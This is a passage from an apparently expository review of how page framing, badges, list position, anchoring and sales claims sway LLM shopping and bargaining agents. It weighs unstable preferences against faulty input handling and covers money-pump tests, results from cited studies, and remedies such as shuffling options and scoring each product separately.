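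Every model chose the better version more often in the pleasurable contexts, on average more than twice as often. Calling the purchase a treat had the largest effect, an increase of 248% over an ordinary purchase, and the gift card had the smallest, at 36%. When the shopper said only "I need a chef's knife", the models' choices were closer to those in the pleasurable contexts than to those in the practical ones, so most of the difference came from the practical contexts steering them toward the cheaper version.

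Several of these contexts change what the user needs, or at least what an assistant should conclude about it. A shopper who doesn't want to overpay has stated a preference about price, although Sun and colleagues say their contexts never mention it. Someone buying a treat is probably willing to spend more, and a good assistant would take that into account. The researchers suggest that the models may be inferring the user's preferences. The 248% is therefore weak evidence of a framing effect.

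Changing the source of the money comes much closer to changing only the description. The shopper keeps any unspent amount in both cases, so the more expensive knife costs the same. The cases aren't identical, because a gift card often works in only one shop, which makes a dollar left on it worth a little less than a dollar in the bank. That small difference probably doesn't justify buying the better version 36% more often.

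If the contexts made the models care more about quality and less about price, both changes should appear when the researchers vary prices and descriptions. Both appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and context where the researchers could measure them. Only one appeared in another 62%, and in 12% both changes were in the opposite direction. The contexts influenced a model most when it was nearly indifferent without them. Letting the four Qwen3 models reason first didn't reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them.

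Earlier purchases also affected the models' choices. Seven smaller models answered eight questions about other products before a neutral one. They chose the better version 49% of the time after eight practical contexts and 74% of the time after eight pleasurable ones. An agent that remembers a user's past treats might therefore spend more on the next ordinary purchase. This could be a reasonable guess about the user's tastes, but the user didn't ask the agent to make it.

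Most of these contexts come from the user, but the shop designs its own page and can replace a list sorted by price with staff recommendations while the user's need stays the same. We can't tell from Sun and colleagues' data whether this leaves the user worse off, because the more expensive products really were better. Their standard fishing reel cost $29.99 and suited fresh water, while the better one cost $69.99 and could also handle light saltwater fishing. Whether the extra $40 is wasted depends on where the user fishes, which the agent can't learn from a gift card or a page's layout.

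## Two explanations and what each predicts

A badge that changes what an agent buys may have changed how the agent ranks the products (unstable preferences), or only what it notices or believes about them (faulty input handling). Both can lead to the same purchases, so a record of what the agent bought isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Choice with frames

In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write *c*(*A*, *f*) for the option a decision maker chooses from a set *A* under a frame *f*. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. Information that matters to the outcome isn't a frame. For example, a matchmaker who picks different men for different women isn't showing a framing effect, because each pairing is a different outcome. A "best seller" badge is therefore a frame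 only if it carries no information about the product.

If preferences are unstable, each frame has its own ranking:

*c*(*A*, *f*) = the option in *A* that ranks highest under the ranking for *f*

If the fault lies in input handling, there is one fixed ranking, and the frame determines which options the agent takes in. Call that set *N*(*A*, *f*):

*c*(*A*, *f*) = the option in *N*(*A*, *f*) that ranks highest under the fixed ranking

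The frame may also change what the agent believes about an option it has noticed. If so, the agent applies its fixed ranking to the options as it believes them to be.

Both accounts can fit any record of purchases in which each page appears once. Unstable preferences fit if each page has its own ranking, with the purchased product at the top. Faulty input handling fits with any fixed ranking if the agent took in only the product it bought. If the agent buys different products on repeated visits to a page, both accounts still fit if the ranking, or the set of products the agent takes in, varies at random in the same proportions as the purchases. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they show that fitting the purchases is no evidence for either account.

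A researcher can learn more by changing the options under a fixed frame. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, an agent notices product *x* first, then *y*, then *z*, but can consider only two products. It likes *z* best and *x* least. When offered all three, it considers *x* and *y* and buys *y*. When offered only *y* and *z*, it buys *z*. The first purchase implies a ranking with *y* above *z*, and the second implies the reverse, so one ranking per frame can't explain both purchases if the frame didn't change.

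A defender of the unstable-preferences explanation can reply that removing *x* from the page changes the frame. Faulty input handling is even harder to rule out, since a lapse of attention could explain any purchase. Researchers can test it only if they commit in advance to what an agent could plausibly miss, which is very little on a page with two products and two prices.

Salant and Rubinstein also show how easily an observer can confuse preference with attention. Suppose one agent prefers *a* but notices *b* first, and another prefers *b* but notices *a* first. Each buys what it noticed first when it considers one product, and what it prefers when it considers both. An observer who doesn't know how many products an agent considered sees only that both agents sometimes buy *a* and sometimes buy *b*. With that information, the observer could infer what each agent noticed first from the choices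 where it considered one product, and what it prefers from the choices where it considered both. Experiments on language-model agents can get closer to knowing what an agent considered by controlling what it reads.

### One purchase explained both ways

Suppose a shop sells two identical pairs of headphones, one for $130 and one for $140, and either is worth $160 to the user. Without badges, the agent buys the cheaper pair. When the shop adds a "best seller" badge to the more expensive pair, the agent buys that one, and the user pays $10 more. Either of two calculations could lead to this purchase.

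| Explanation | Score of the plain pair | Score of the pair with the badge |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable preference: the badge itself adds 15 | 160 − 130 = 30 | 160 − 140 + 15 = 35 |
| Changed belief: the badge suggests a product worth $175 | 160 − 130 = 30 | 175 − 140 = 35 |

Both calculations lead to the same choice at every price. The agent prefers the pair with the badge until it costs $145, so the badge has a price-equivalent of $15 either way. The values in *A Cue's Hidden Price* therefore show how large an effect is, but not what causes it.

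The two explanations predict different choices once the agent learns that both pairs came off the same production line and that the shop hands out badges at random. An agent with a mistaken belief lowers its estimate from $175 to $160 and buys the cheaper pair. An agent with an unstable preference already knew the pairs were identical and still pays the extra $10.

### Three other explanations

If the page doesn't show that the two pairs are identical, the agent may be making a reasonable inference from the badge, like the diner who switched to steak. In that case, it has read the page properly and has a stable aim.

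A second possibility is that the user never said what mattered. An agent told to buy "good headphones" has to decide for itself how much to spend on better sound, or whether the user would enjoy owning a popular model. Buchanan and Foster measured such default preferences in their portfolio experiment by fitting a score to each model's choices,

score = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

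where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All 12 models disliked risk, but β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Take one portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with 5% and 10%. By these estimates, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. Both could have read the numbers correctly, and neither knows what the investor wants.

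These models did not reason before answering, and models that do may have a different default. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that, without a stated objective, reasoning models tend to maximize expected money and ignore risk. A user who leaves the trade-off open therefore gets the model's default, which may be wrong for that user even if it is stable.

The remaining explanation is weak bargaining, which applies only when the agent haggles. Suppose the agent wants the lowest price and knows that a rival shop sells the headphones for $130. The seller opens at $150, and the agent agrees to $140 without mentioning the rival. The agent understands the facts and its preferences are sound, but it hasn't used what it knows, much like the agents in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales.

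### Tests that could separate them

Five tests can help distinguish these explanations. The researcher can ask the agent to restate the facts; reorder or reword the page; state the user's trade-offs in full; have the agent score each product separately; or offer the agent a series of trades that ends where it began, but at a loss. The table gives each explanation's predictions for the agent that pays $140. For weak bargaining, $140 is the price the agent negotiated.

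| Explanation | Restating the facts | Clearer page, badge still there | User's trade-offs stated in full | Products scored separately | Trades that end at a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable preference | Correct | Still overpays | Still overpays | Badge raises the score | Keeps trading |
| Faulty input handling | Errors or gaps | Stops overpaying | May still overpay | Cheaper pair scores higher | Refuses if the terms are clear |
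| Reasonable inference | Correct, but expects better quality from the badge | Still overpays | Still overpays until it learns that the badge means nothing | Badge raises the score | Stops when the badge proves uninformative |
| No stated preference | Correct | Could go either way | Stops overpaying | Depends on what it assumes about the user | Stops if the user rules out such costs |
| Weak bargaining | Correct | Still overpays | Still overpays | Cheaper pair scores higher | Refuses |

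If the agent is asked to restate the facts before buying, its answer becomes part of the context and may correct the lapse the researcher wanted to detect. If it is asked afterwards, a correct answer shows only that the agent can find the prices when asked, not that it used them when it bought, so an incorrect answer is more informative.

Both explanations allow the page's presentation to affect the agent's choice, so the direction of a change is more informative than the change itself. The researcher can keep the badge but put the two prices next to each other at the end of the page. If the agent had overlooked a price, it should now buy the cheaper pair. That result alone could also fit unstable preferences, because the new layout might produce its own ranking. A fixed aim with occasional lapses becomes the simpler explanation if the agent buys the cheaper pair on a dozen different clear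 pages and the more expensive pair only on cluttered ones.

The results of reversing the order of options can be hard to interpret. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, and it picked the option labeled A in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A when it has to choose. They support this by showing that a single ranking fits models' choices much better after averaging over both orders.

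A model that gives extra weight to the first option would give the same answers without being indifferent. Suppose it values the car at $4,000 and being listed first at $2,500. Offered $3,000 or the car, it picks whichever comes first. In either order, it takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders would improve the fit here too, because it cancels the bonus for first place. Salant and Rubinstein give a related warning that an agent that takes the first satisfactory option on a list appears indifferent among all the satisfactory options, although it may consider some much better than others.

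Stating the trade-offs works best in two steps, because a single instruction can remove two explanations at once. The user could first say that only price and sound quality matter, and that each extra dollar must buy at least a dollar's worth of better sound. The agent no longer has to invent a preference, but it may still believe that the badge indicates better sound. The user could then add that the pairs are identical and that the shop assigns badges at random. If the agent can repeat all this and still pays $140 when $130 would do, its preference is most likely unstable. If it stops paying extra, the cause is less clear, because an obedient agent may follow the user's rule even if its own preference is unstable.

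Separate scores work better for studying decoys and positions than badges, because an agent that sees one product at a time has no decoy or list in front of it but still sees the badge. A mismatch between the agent's scores and its choices could come from the change of task, even if the agent made no error in the shop. According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a fully rational agent should produce the same order whether it chooses between pairs or ranks a whole list, but the two orders are very unlikely to match in practice.

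All five tests should use the same role and the same user. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) recommends checking a model's consistency within one role at a time, since it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. For example, an agent that is frugal for one user and extravagant for another may be correctly following each user's preferences.

### A money pump with two pairs of headphones

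A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with what it had at the start but less money. Gustafsson (2022) gives the classic version in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. If it instead pays $2 for every trade, each round costs $6.

Moving a badge can do the same with only two products. Take the agent for which a badge adds 15 to a product's score. The user already owns one pair of the headphones. The shop puts a badge on the other pair and offers to trade it for the user's pair plus $10. Since 15 is more than 10, the agent accepts. The shop then moves the badge to the pair it has just received and offers to swap back for another $10, and the agent accepts again.

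| | Pair the user owns | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First | $0 |
| After swapping for the pair with the badge | Second | $10 |
| After the badge moves and the agent swaps back | First | $20 |
| After eight such rounds | First | $160 |

After eight rounds, the user has paid the full $160 that the headphones are worth and owns the same pair as before.

An agent that took the badge as evidence might accept the first swap, but when the badge moves to the pair it has just given up, it learns that the shop's badges don't reliably identify the better product. If it remembers the first offer, it should soon stop paying. An agent that had missed a price on a crowded page should refuse from the start, because it is unlikely to overlook anything in a short offer to swap identical headphones for $10.

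This works only if the agent can see its earlier trades, so the test should keep them in its context. If the software instead starts each trade in a new context, even an agent that reasons well from the badge can lose money repeatedly, because it never sees the badge move.

The philosopher Rabinowicz describes a further condition, which is that the exploiter doesn't know more than the agent. If a shop knows its badges are meaningless but the agent takes them seriously, the shop is profiting from a false belief, which is ordinary deception. For the test to reveal an unstable preference, the agent must know from the start that the headphones are identical and the badges arbitrary.

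Refusing the trades doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are stable either. A common objection to money-pump arguments is that an agent can avoid the loss by looking ahead, or by making a plan and keeping to it. Gustafsson replies that other versions of the pump work even on agents that look ahead, and that sticking to a plan has its own problems. The objection still matters when testing a shopping agent, because an agent that detects the pattern may decline the swaps but still overpay for the next product with a badge in an ordinary shop.

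Andrews cites work from 2025 in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed money-pump trades to exploit language models with circular preferences. He also describes indices that measure inconsistency by how much money an adversary could in principle extract, though a small change in the agent's choices can change these indices sharply.

### Preferences made up on the spot

The tests assume that an agent has a ranking, which it can apply correctly or incorrectly. That is doubtful even for people. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked volunteers about pairs of bets, such as a near-certain win of $4 and a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many chose the near-certain win but put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic and others came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects what they prefer.

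*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to the annotators whose judgments developers use to train language models. When annotators rated how harmful various requests were, their ratings of requests for the same thing depended on the wording, perhaps because a phrase such as "boron control systems" sounds more alarming than "boron levels". A model trained on such ratings may learn to respond to the wording as well.

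The distinction between an unstable preference and a misreading is even less clear for a language model. A person who has forgotten about the shop may still want good headphones at a low price, but a model produces a preference only in response to text, which always has some wording and order. Even a request for the model's real ranking is another prompt with its own frame. We can therefore observe *c*(*A*, *f*) for as many frames as we like, but never *c*(*A*) alone.

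Whether an agent's preference is stable also depends on how the options are described. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2008) points out that a decision maker may not perceive an object objectively. If the agent perceives "headphones" and "best-selling headphones" as different things, it can have a fixed ranking that puts the second above the first. To a user who considers them the same product, the agent's preference is unstable because it changes with the label.

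For a buying agent, though, there is good reason to use the user's description, because the user pays for and receives the headphones, not the badge. Researchers can also test whether clearer facts stop an agent from overpaying without deciding whether the model had a ranking before it was asked.

### Evidence for stable rankings

Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that language models do have stable preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

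Φ((μ of *x* − μ of *y*) / √(σ² of *x* + σ² of *y*))

where Φ converts the gap in value, measured in units of noise, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 99.9%.

Larger models fitted this description better. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little across seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings of the question and different labels for the options. They also remained stable when the question followed a long, unrelated programming task. Mazeika and colleagues could predict an outcome's value from a model's internal activity while it processed the outcome's description, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. This suggests that a model may assign a value to an outcome before comparing it with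 anything else.

Other studies also found fairly consistent rankings. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their choices generally avoided cycles, and the exceptions occurred only in versions trained for conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest of the 12 models in Buchanan and Foster's study, at 0.857 on a scale where 1 means no cycles. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods almost exactly as if it were maximizing a fixed utility function, and did so more consistently than people. He notes that more goods and budgets would make the test harder. He also cites a 2025 study in which giving models a role, such as "economist", substantially reduced this kind of consistency.

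These results don't rule out the badge pump, which needs two frames. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, as did Buchanan and Foster when they tested for cycles, which removes any effect of position. An agent could have one consistent ranking when the badge is on one pair of headphones and a different consistent ranking when it is on the other, and still lose $20 a round.

As with Buchanan and Foster's portfolios, a change in presentation matters mainly when a model is nearly indifferent. Shifting the gap in the formula by 0.5 can raise a 50% probability to 69%, but can lower a 99.9% probability only to 99.4%. Most of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes differ from one another much more than similar products in a shop do, where sellers compete for nearly tied choices.

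Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the stability of models' rankings by writing seven versions of 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements, ordered from worst outcome to best. When models compared two versions of the same statement, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model has a stable ranking, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same alternative. Only 59.5% of the seven-version series met this condition, though most showed a clear upward trend.

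The test is strict because one slightly lower result among the seven is enough to fail a series. It can also be too easy, because a series passes if the model's choices don't change at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its series showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without clear evidence that the improvements had any effect. In some of these, the statement may have been so good or so bad that every version gave the same result.

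Larger models weren't consistently better on this test. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%. Reasoning raised the rates to 58.6% and 74.3%. We would expect this improvement if models have a ranking but don't always apply it in a quick answer, although reasoning could also help a model construct a more consistent preference on the spot.

Moral choices show a similar mixture. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of dilemmas that differed in severity and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices. No model's choices fitted such a ranking in all 12 sets.

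Some apparent rankings may come from forcing a model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the same countries with two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. The ratings were more uniform when the model could give a neutral answer, and a hierarchy of countries appeared when it couldn't. A shopping agent that has to put one product in the cart is also forced to choose, so its choice may suggest a preference that it would not report if "either one" were an acceptable answer.

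Finally, the ranking a model gives when questioned may not determine what it does. In Mazeika and colleagues' own test of open-ended answers, the largest models named their highest-valued option a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An agent's answers about headphones are therefore weak evidence of how it will choose in a shop, where it also has to search, read and compare.

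## What changes when the input or the instructions change

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent these mistakes, including replacing web pages with plain text, telling agents what the user wants, warning them, having them reason for longer and having them score each option separately. Whether a remedy works is also evidence about the cause. For example, if an agent stops overpaying once the prices are easier to see, it was probably overlooking them before.

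### Identical products with one difference

The simplest test in the mock shop ACES used eight listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. Allouah and colleagues didn't tell the agents which attribute mattered, but almost any user would want the cheaper of two identical products. The table shows how often each model missed the better listing. An agent choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time.

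| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

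Most models made fewer errors when the price gap was larger, as we would expect from agents that favor lower prices but sometimes overlook small differences. Randomly fluctuating preferences would produce the same pattern, because a fluctuation is less likely to outweigh a larger gap. The newer models' errors cost little. GPT-4.1's errors at a 1% discount cost less than 0.1% of the price on average, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.5's errors at a 10% discount cost about 3%.

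The agents had to explain their choices, and Allouah and colleagues found three types of explanation among the errors. Sometimes the model described all the products as identical, mostly when the difference was small, which suggests that it had missed it. Sometimes it acknowledged the better listing but gave a weak reason for rejecting it, such as that the lower price was a display error or that it preferred the "most common price point". And sometimes it acknowledged the better listing but chose another without giving a reason, as we would expect if its preferences were unstable. A model's written explanation may not reflect what determined its choice, so this evidence is only suggestive.

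The models did much better when the user named a requirement, such as a $25 budget, a pink stapler or a particular brand. GPT-4o, which missed the higher rating in most trials, made no errors on these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 made errors only on color, in 3.8% of trials. A pink stapler is easier to spot than a rating difference of a tenth of a star, but GPT-4o could evidently find a fact on the page when its instructions made the choice depend on it.

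### A text list in place of a web page

Agents still favored certain positions when Allouah and colleagues gave them the same products as a structured text list without pictures, to test whether the preference came from misreading screenshots. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product's odds of being chosen were 7.5 times as high in first position as in last. With GPT-4.1 they were 2.9 times as high. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third position, where the odds were twice those in last position.

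Converting the coefficients into money, as was done earlier for the top row, gives a more mixed result. The table shows the price increases that would cancel out the advantage of the best position over the worst and the advantage of an "Overall Pick" badge.

| Model | Best position, web page | Best position, text list | Badge, web page | Badge, text list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 260% | 118% | 92% | 168% |
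| GPT-4.1 | 287% | 68% | 65% | 178% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 52% | 138% | 253% |

These figures are extrapolated well beyond most of the prices in the experiment, and Gemini's text-list results come from only 800 choices. But for all three models, position was worth less in the text list than in the screenshot, and the badge was worth more. The screenshot may therefore have caused part of the position effect. The badge was a small label on the page but a field next to the price and rating in the text list, which may have made it harder to overlook.

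*A Cue's Hidden Price* found something similar with Jev, the model that returns probabilities. When Jev received the two products as a structured object instead of ordinary text, the value of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% of the price to 10.8%. A cleaner format can therefore help an agent read the facts but also make it more responsive to sales claims. Software that converts listings into plain tables would have to remove such claims, or mark them as unverified, to protect the user.

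### Telling the agent what matters

Allouah and colleagues told agents not to be influenced by a product's position, but most of the position effect remained. Without the instruction, being in the top row of the web page multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With it, those factors fell to 2.8, 2.7 and 1.5. They describe Claude's change as statistically insignificant, but it is more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably helped a little.

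The user told the agents that position doesn't matter, so the lack of a stated preference can't explain the remaining position effect. The agents either didn't detect the influence of position or couldn't correct for it, which suggests that the problem lies in how they process the input.

Another sentence, "The user is price sensitive", had a much larger effect. The next table again gives the price increase that would cancel out each advantage. Its default figures differ somewhat from the earlier ones because they come from a repeat of the experiment in September 2025.

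| Model | Top row, default | Top row, ignore position and favor price | Badge, default | Badge, ignore position and favor price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 11% | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 7% | 64% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −3% | 205% | 4% |

The agents could always read the prices, but their instructions hadn't said how much price mattered. Much of the apparent value of the top row and the badge therefore came from that omission. The top row still multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 1.8 with Claude and GPT-4.1, but a seller could no longer charge much more for a product because it was there.

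The sentence also made the agents give much less weight to quality. By default, Claude Sonnet 4 would accept a price 32% higher for an extra 0.1 stars, but with the new instructions it would accept a price only 4% higher. A user who only wanted to avoid waste could end up with a noticeably worse product.

Cherep and colleagues found an even sharper response when they gave six models short user profiles in ABxLab. If the profile said the user "doesn't trust recommendations from experts", the endorsement's effect almost vanished and occasionally reversed, while price and rating kept their influence. If it said the user highly values such recommendations, the agents nearly always bought the endorsed product and largely stopped responding to price and rating. Profiles about a tight budget or highly rated products worked the same way.

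Cherep and colleagues compare the profiles to switches, because agents followed the stated preference whatever the trade-off. People rarely mean such statements so absolutely. Someone who values expert reviews of cameras would still object to paying double just because a seller had written "recommended by experts" on the page.

These results fit an agent that has no stated preference to follow and so relies on whatever cues the page offers, or one that infers quality from an endorsement until the user says not to. They are harder to reconcile with a fixed attraction to endorsements, although an obedient agent could have such an attraction and suppress it when asked.

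Instructions worked much better against endorsements than against position, perhaps because a model can identify and disregard an endorsement in the text, whereas the advantage of being first isn't stated there.

### Shuffling the options

If instructions can't remove a position effect, the software around the model can change the order instead. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* shuffled a list of songs separately for each agent, so that a preference for early positions couldn't favor any one song overall. In a shop, this would be fair to the sellers but would do little for an individual user, whose agent still sees one order and may choose badly because of it.

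Software can present the options to the model in several orders and combine the answers. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that process sound, notes in its review of earlier work that averaging over orders consistently reduces position bias but takes more computation. Eight products can appear in 40,320 orders, but eight rotations of the list put every product in every position once.

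Showing an agent the same list in just two orders can reveal that position is deciding its choice. Suppose a shop lists identical headphones at $130 and $140, and the agent always buys the pair listed first. Reversing the list changes its choice, so the software can detect the effect of position and compare the two prices directly.

Another approach is to measure a model's position bias and correct for it. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) tests one method that places a known right answer at each position in a list five times, shuffling the other options, and then uses the resulting pattern to adjust the model's later choices. This correction would need regular updating because a new release can reverse a model's bias, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

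Shuffling the order of products doesn't remove the effect of wording. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an expert recommendation was worth 25.7% of the price with GPT-4o when the recommended headphones came first and 13.1% when they came second. With the two orders balanced, it was still worth 19.8%. For some newer models, wording is a bigger problem than order. In two of Tang and colleagues' tests, changing positions altered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points, whereas a false sales figure on a wrong product lowered every model's accuracy in the shopping test by at least 18.5 points.

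### Waiting for every offer

A similar remedy for the first-proposal effect would be to hold back proposals until they have all arrived or a time limit has passed. This would also show whether Microsoft's agents stopped too early or favored the first message in the list. If they favored the first message, the software would also have to shuffle the proposals.

Training can also teach an agent to look beyond the highest opening bid. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent bargained with three buyers over an item listed at $34.99. A rule kept all the opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50, so the agent could infer almost nothing from them about each buyer's budget. The untrained agent immediately pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached the buyer with a budget of $40.11. Selling to that buyer at the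 list price would have brought in at least $9.59 more.

After reinforcement learning, the agent asked all three counterparties for the list price before choosing one to bargain with. The untrained agent's mistake looks like weak bargaining, since it had no reason to treat a slightly higher first bid as a sign of a larger budget. Training may have changed the agent's goal as well as its skill, because the paper suggests that untrained models prioritize closing a deal over getting a good price.

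### Warnings and longer reasoning

Takenami and colleagues tested two ways to protect buyers from high opening offers. The first was to tell the buyer that the seller was using the anchoring effect. The second was to use a reasoning model as the buyer (OpenAI's o1 or Alibaba's QwQ), which works through a problem at length before replying. GPT-4o sold to GPT-4o and o1, and Qwen2.5 sold to Qwen2.5 and QwQ. The table shows how much utility each buyer lost compared with negotiating against an ordinary seller.

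| Buyer | Reasoning model | Loss without a warning | Loss with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | No | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | Yes | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but without a warning, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o. QwQ is better evidence because Alibaba developed it from Qwen2.5, and it lost less than Qwen2.5 with or without a warning. The warning alone halved Qwen2.5's loss, so a model can benefit from a warning without long reasoning.

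The warned QwQ buyer's loss of 0.00 is an average of widely varying results. It did better than before in some negotiations and worse in others. On average, it paid about halfway between the two sides' targets, the same as with an ordinary seller. The warned GPT-4o buyer still paid a price about 95% of the way from its own target to the seller's.

In one negotiation over the apartment from the earlier dialogues, the warned GPT-4o faced an opening price of $2,850 and settled at $2,400. With o1 as the warned buyer, the price was $1,950. The researchers read 50 pairs of negotiations with the same opening price, and o1 paid less than GPT-4o in 35 of them. Some of the difference reflects better bargaining in general, since o1 also got lower prices from ordinary sellers.

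The warning told buyers that the seller had inflated the opening price on purpose, which gave them a good reason to discount it. A buyer that had taken the high price as a sign of quality should then stop doing so, and QwQ's recovery fits this explanation. GPT-4o had the same information but made little use of it, like the agents in the car sales that knew the other side's priorities but didn't use them to bargain. This suggests that GPT-4o is weak at bargaining, and practice is the natural remedy. The buyer trained by reinforcement learning did get better prices, but they improved as much with ordinary sellers as with manipulative ones.

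*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found that reasoning reduces anchoring without eliminating it. Reasoning models did best in its tests, while most of the models showed at least as much anchoring as people usually do.

Longer reasoning may not help against every tactic. Halimeh and colleagues predicted that it would protect agents against influences that work automatically, such as a preselected product, but make them more susceptible to influences that invite reflection, because they would think about those more. Reasoning offered no obvious protection against false sales figures in Tang and colleagues' results. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost almost as much accuracy as GPT-4o, which is at least compatible with the second prediction.

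### Scoring each option alone

Rajput and colleagues scored each label separately on Jev by asking a yes/no question about it. With this method, adding other labels changed the ratio between two labels' scores by less than about 2%, so the answers barely depended on which other labels were included.

The remedy also made Jev less accurate. Choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list. With 128 labels, accuracy was 69.3% with separate yes/no questions and 84.9% with the list. Some of Jev's dependence on the list was evidently useful, perhaps because similar labels help define one another.

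Another test by Rajput and colleagues makes simple distraction an unlikely cause. When they added up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to a request that asked Jev to choose between two labels, the average probabilities changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Extra text had almost no effect unless it added an option to the same list, which suggests that Jev evaluates the options in a list jointly. A shopping agent's response to a decoy may have a different cause, because Jev was classifying messages that each had a correct label.

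A recommendation system in *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) applies the same idea to products. It scores each candidate separately for the same user and then sorts the scores, so the order in which the candidates are listed can't affect the ranking. The paper shows why this might help by giving DeepSeek-R1 a list of musical instruments and changing the position of the product the user later chose. The model ranked that product noticeably higher when it was listed first than when it was listed tenth or twentieth.

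If the agent knows the cameras' prices and the user's valuations, scoring each camera separately should lose nothing, since value minus price doesn't depend on what else is for sale. Separate scoring is riskier when the agent needs the other products to judge what a fair price is.

### Anchoring inside the model

Takenami and colleagues' remedies show what reduces anchoring, but not where in the model it arises. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, examined the internals of four small models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked 100 factual questions with numerical answers, each with nine options. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained a low number, a high number or, in the control version, a string of X's.

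A model gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, before it chooses. Owusu and colleagues measured the right answer's lead over the answer that matched the slot machine's number,

*m* = logit of the right answer − logit of the slot machine's number

The irrelevant number reduced this lead in all four models, by between 0.12 and 7.10 on average. A reduction of 0.12 raises the odds of the irrelevant number against the right answer by about 13%, while one of 7.10 multiplies them by more than 1,000. The right answer remains the more likely of the two if its original lead was larger than the reduction.

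The researchers then looked for the internal connections that carry this effect. They ran the control version but replaced the signals on all but a selected set of connections with those from the version with the number. If the right answer regains its lead, the selected connections account for the effect. In the base 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 5% of the connections recovered about 92% of the lead lost to a low number. In the Llama model trained to follow instructions, 5% recovered only 41%, so the effect isn't always so concentrated.

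The connections involved were largely the same for low and high numbers, with about two thirds of the top 5% in common. That fits a general pull toward a number in the context, high or low. The questions were factual and a number from a slot machine isn't evidence about the answer, so a preference can't explain the effect. At least some anchoring in these models is therefore faulty input handling.

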